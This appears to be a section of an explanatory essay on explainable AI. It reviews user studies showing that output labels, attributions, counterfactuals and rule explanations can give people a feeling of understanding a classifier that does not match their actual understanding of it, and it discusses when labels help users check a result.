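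| Sixt and colleagues, 2022 | Invertible neural network, for two invented animals | 240 people, 192 after exclusions, identified the relevant attributes | Highlighted concepts or counterfactuals | Grid of inputs and outputs | 32.2% with concepts, 84.5% with counterfactuals, 80.8% with the grid |

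## When labels make users feel they understand more than they do

A user who reads "factory: machine, worker, conveyor belt" can understand every word and still be wrong about the classifier. Classifier B from the earlier example recognizes factories by a watermark, but users who see only its labels will think it looks for machinery. They may also feel sure of this, because the labels make such good sense. What people loosely call understanding covers three different things here:

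| What the user may have | How a researcher can measure it | A typical user of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | Ask what the labels mean and which objects they name | Has it |
| Understanding of the model | Ask what the classifier relies on, or what it will output in new cases | Lacks it |
| A feeling of understanding | Ask how well the user thinks they understand | Has it |

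Performance tests, like those in the previous section, can measure how well users understand the model. Questionnaires are easier to run and more common, but they measure only how well users feel they understand it.

### Clinicians' ratings of explanations and of a model

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems separate questions about the explanation and the model. The model was a neural network that uses 55 features, such as age and heart rate, to estimate the risk that a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

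Each participant saw five patients, whose records the researchers had made by altering real ones. The model had rated all five as high-risk. For each patient, participants saw three explanations:

- Attribution: a score for each measurement, showing how much it raised or lowered the risk.
- Counterfactual: changes to a few measurements that would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold.
- Rule: a few conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that together are enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group, almost regardless of the other measurements.

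None of these is a plain list of labels, though an attribution is close to a weighted list of labels. After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| It increased my understanding of how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
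| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The averages all lie between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Participants rated their understanding of the explanation higher than their understanding of the model for all three types, as one would expect if people can follow an explanation without feeling that they grasp the model. But the overall gap is only 0.14 points, and participants rated whether they understood the explanation but whether their understanding of the model had increased. A clinician who already felt familiar with the model could reasonably disagree that it had.

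Both ratings are also self-reports, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge may not match objective measures. Participants did not have to predict the model's output for a sixth patient. Those who trusted machine-learning models more at the start said they understood the explanations better, by 0.34 points for each extra point of trust. Trust may make people read more carefully, but it may also make them more willing to agree.

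The study had one measure of behavior, in which participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated that the patient was in danger and could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed the rank of 0.68 features each time. The explanations therefore influenced participants' views of the patient. A clinician who moves "lactate" up the list has formed a new opinion about what matters for that patient, but that opinion may not match what the model relied on.

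### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also understand an accurate explanation and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, designed questions to detect this. They recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person was at high risk of a chronic disease. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could ensure that every explanation was faithful, which ruled out unfaithful explanations as a cause of wrong conclusions.

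For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information in the explanation, so the correct answer was "true" or "false". The other was about related information missing from the explanation, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature. A reader can tell from the chart whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the bars show only the size of each feature's importance. A participant who says that a higher BMI would raise the risk didn't learn that from the chart and is probably relying on general knowledge about health.

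| Explanation | Information it leaves out | Correct about information it contains | Correct about information it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of each feature's importance | Whether a feature raises or lowers the risk | 68% | About 20% |
| Map of how the output changes as two features vary | How important the two features are | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual that changes two features | How important the two features are | 53% | 39% |
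| The complete formula or tree | The combined effect of features | 50% | About 27% |

In the last column, the 39% is a published figure, and the others are rough estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The estimates for the bar chart and the map are well below this, so participants tended to believe that the explanation had told them something it hadn't, rather than guessing. The result for the complete model is harder to interpret, because a skilled reader could in principle work out a lot from a whole formula or tree.

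Participants who did well on questions about the information in the explanations also made this mistake, doing about as badly on the other questions as everyone else.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When a question concerned information the explanation contained, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. The reverse tended to be true for information the explanation left out, although the difference was statistically significant only for the bar chart and the complete model. This may be partly because unsure people choose "cannot infer", but the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.875).

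Xuan and colleagues call comprehension a double-edged sword because people misread the two easiest explanations most often. Their study gives good evidence that people over-interpret even easy, accurate explanations, but weaker evidence that they over-interpret the easiest ones most. On questions about information the explanation left out, counterfactuals did reliably better than the other three types, but the easiest type, the map, was not reliably worse than the hardest, the complete model. Participants also complained that counterfactuals lacked detail, and people who notice that something is missing have a reason to answer "cannot infer". The study therefore doesn't establish that ease causes over-interpretation.

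A list of labels leaves out more than any of these explanations does, and researchers could test it the same way. Suppose a system runs an object detector alongside its classifier and outputs "factory: machine, worker, conveyor belt". The user knows nothing else about the system.

| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The system listed a worker | True |
| The system listed a sofa | False |
| The machine mattered more than the worker | Cannot infer |
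| Without the conveyor belt, the class would have been different | Cannot infer |
| The classifier used all three objects | Cannot infer |

The share of users who answer "true" to any of the last three statements would measure how often users over-interpret the list. This test would work even if the researchers didn't know how the classifier reaches its decisions, whereas a test of which attributes the classifier relies on would not.

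Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers can warn users about everything an explanation leaves out. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, but haven't tested this. Importance charts led people to make wrong inferences about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, which is a reason for caution about pairing one with a list of labels. Weights with plus and minus signs, like those in the "golf course" formula, would also show the direction of each feature's effect.

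### When a more precise explanation is a bad sign

Sometimes an explanation contains a clue that the classifier is faulty, and the user has to recognize it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people recognize such clues. Their 59 participants, from a German university's participant pool, looked at pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and saw whether an AI system had judged each situation dangerous. The researchers simulated the system, so they could decide what it would appear to rely on.

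Each explanation consisted of five other pictures that the system supposedly treated as similar to the original. The researchers varied four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, what the person was doing, and the background. If the system relied on a feature, all five pictures shared it with the original. Otherwise, only two or three did. Participants then rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

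Suppose the original picture shows someone walking near the tracks in front of a brick shed. Five pictures of people walking near the tracks suggest that the system has learned something about danger. If all five also show the shed, they match the original more closely, but they suggest that the system relies on the shed and may fail at another stretch of track. Image classifiers are known to make this kind of mistake, such as failing to recognize cows on a beach. An informed participant should therefore rate the system lower when the background stays the same.

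| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures shared it | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave higher ratings when the three relevant features stayed the same, but they didn't give lower ratings when the background stayed the same. The small difference for background could easily be due to chance. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for the same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Of the rest, 14 rated the same background higher, and only five rated a varied one higher.

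When the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They favored a system that seemed to ignore what mattered most and rely on something irrelevant, although an instruction video had warned them that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether a system can handle new images.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have considered which features matter for danger, an easier question than how the system used them. This resembles belief projection, because people again substitute their own view of the scene for the classifier's. But we can't tell from the ratings whether participants overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and thought it harmless. Asking them "Does the system use the background?" would distinguish the two.

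The study used pictures, so its results apply only partly to words. A label such as "brick shed" would make the background easier to notice, because users wouldn't have to spot it in five pictures. They would still have to realize that a shed is a poor reason to call a situation dangerous, and the study's results are most worrying here. Many users might consider "person, close to track, walking, brick shed" better than the same list without the shed because it describes the picture more fully.

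The meaning of the extra label also depends on the system's design. In a concept bottleneck model that gives "brick shed" a large weight, the label is a warning that the classifier relies on brick sheds. If a separate detector produced the label, it means only that the detector found a shed. If the system has no label for sheds, the list will not show a fault that the five pictures might have revealed.

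### Explanations without information

If any explanation makes people feel that they understand, one with no useful information should too. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues on how such "placebic" explanations affect users' trust. A placebic version of the factory labels might be "objects, surfaces, structures", which would fit almost any photograph. If people felt they understood the classifier as well with this list as with "machine, worker, conveyor belt", the feeling would not depend on what the labels named.

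Trust and the feeling of understanding are different, so an experiment with empty labels would have to measure both. Brown and colleagues had no placebic condition, so some of the understanding and trust their clinicians reported may have come from receiving an explanation, whatever its content.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) later studied real explanations. Xuan and colleagues report that people in that study who saw how much each feature contributed to a single decision drew conclusions about the whole model and overestimated how much they understood. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a topic far more deeply than they do.

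Output labels could easily produce the same illusion, because each list describes only one input. Someone who has seen "conveyor belt" beside "factory" ten times may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier recognizes factories by their conveyor belts.

### Why preferring an explanation isn't understanding it

Some researchers ask people which explanation they prefer. Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this for X-CHAR, a system whose explanations are close to output labels. X-CHAR recognizes complex activities from motion sensors, such as those in a smartwatch. It outputs a sequence of simple actions and uses that sequence to determine the class. For example, "enter restroom, use toilet, flush toilet, exit restroom" should be classified as "unhygienic" because the person didn't wash their hands. X-CHAR is therefore a type of concept bottleneck model in which the order of the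 concepts matters.

The researchers recruited 75 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the class the system had assigned and explanations from two methods, then asked which explanation was easy to understand and explained the output better. Some of the competing methods highlighted parts of the raw sensor data or showed similar recordings, while others also used named concepts. The table shows how often people chose X-CHAR's explanation when it was one of the two.

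| Data | Chosen over explanations based on raw sensor data | Chosen over other concept-based explanations | Accuracy of X-CHAR's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing activities | 76.9% | 84.8% | 89% |
| Opportunity, which includes making coffee | 88.4% | 75.6% | 67% |
| Restaurant activities | 71.8% | 82.5% | 97% |

People clearly prefer words to graphs of a watch's acceleration, which few of them can read, but that preference is little evidence that the words were right. Participants chose X-CHAR over explanations based on raw data most often on the Opportunity data, where its concepts were least accurate. They couldn't know the concepts were less accurate there, because they had no independent account of what the person wearing the sensors had done. They also never had to predict the system's output.

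In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for explaining a patient's risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Their model applies rules to predict this risk, and several rules may fit the same patient. The researchers grouped the model's 79 attributes into 29 factors, such as "smoker" and "surgery", and weighted each factor mainly by how often it occurred in the rules that fitted the patient. Twenty-nine people, some of them AI experts, rated each format for four patients on a five-point scale.

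| Format | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of the weighted factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

Experts and non-experts gave similar ratings. The list is essentially a set of output labels with weights, so the result suggests that people find this format attractive. However, the formats differed in grouping, weighting and appearance, and Umbrico and colleagues note that the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

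They also tested whether the weights reflected the model's behavior by replacing the highest-ranked attributes one by one with values from other patients and measuring how far the score for the predicted class fell. The average drop over the first ten replacements was 0.259 with their weighting and 0.039 when they replaced attributes at random, so the weights do reflect something about the model. But ranking attributes by how often they occurred in the rules produced a larger average drop, 0.299. The weighting behind the two preferred formats was somewhat less faithful to the model than a plain count from the rules that people liked least.

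The weights are also easy to misread. To convert a factor's score s to a scale from 0 to 1, the method uses this formula:

displayed weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Since s is never negative, a factor that barely matters still gets a weight just above 0.5. A patient who saw this as 50% might think that the factor accounted for half of her risk. Umbrico and colleagues warn that the scores don't measure medical causes, and that changing a highly weighted factor may not change the prediction. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study tended to make this kind of mistake, drawing conclusions that the explanation didn't support.

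Even a perfect preference test couldn't measure how well people understand a model, because they would have no reason to prefer classifier A's labels to identical labels from classifier B. Preferences are still useful for choosing between explanations that researchers have already found to be faithful, because people are more likely to read an explanation they like.

### When labels are enough to check a result

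Some users don't need to understand the model. An archivist sorting old photographs may only want to know whether "factory" is the right class for a photograph. An odd label such as "beach umbrella" can prompt her to look again, regardless of what the classifier relied on. Brown and colleagues similarly describe explanations as a "second opinion" that clinicians can review. In their study, physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' average rating didn't change. The researchers suggest this is because physicians make more diagnostic decisions, whereas nurses more often follow set procedures.

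Labels work best for such checks when they can conflict with the class. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs, and the archivist opens only those where the labels don't seem to fit the class. The invented figures below compare labels from a separate detector with labels a program chose to suit the class.

| | Separate detector | Labels chosen to suit the class |
|---|---|---|
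| Wrong classes that the labels don't fit | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Correct classes that the labels don't fit | 45 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Photographs the archivist opens | 105 | 10 |
| Errors she finds | 60 | 5 |
| Errors she misses | 40 | 95 |

She finds 60 errors with the separate detector by opening about a tenth of the photographs, but with the other labels she misses almost all the errors and may be more confident in the results than before. A detector that works independently of the classifier is a poor source of explanations but is useful for checking. A language model that names the class and then lists supporting features is poorly suited to checking, because it may choose features that fit a wrong answer.

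In a concept bottleneck model, a wrong label can cause the wrong class, so the two will often be consistent. If the model mistakes a printing press for a loom, it may output the label "loom" and the class "textile mill". The archivist will notice the mistake only if she compares the labels with the photograph, but she can then see where it began.

The user must also be able to recognize a correct result. The archivist can see whether a photograph shows a factory. A nurse who wears X-CHAR's sensors knows whether she washed her hands, so she can check its labels in a way the study's online participants couldn't. But a clinician can't tell by looking at a patient whether he will need intensive care tomorrow, so an explanation may persuade the clinician without providing any way to check the prediction. Brown and colleagues warn that in earlier studies, explanations led to poorer decisions when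 the model's predictions were wrong.

Finally, checking a result is enough only while the user decides one case at a time. An archivist who looks at every photograph can correct classifier B's occasional errors. But if she stops checking, or uses B on photographs from another agency, she is relying on how it will behave in cases she hasn't seen, and she can't learn that from the labels.
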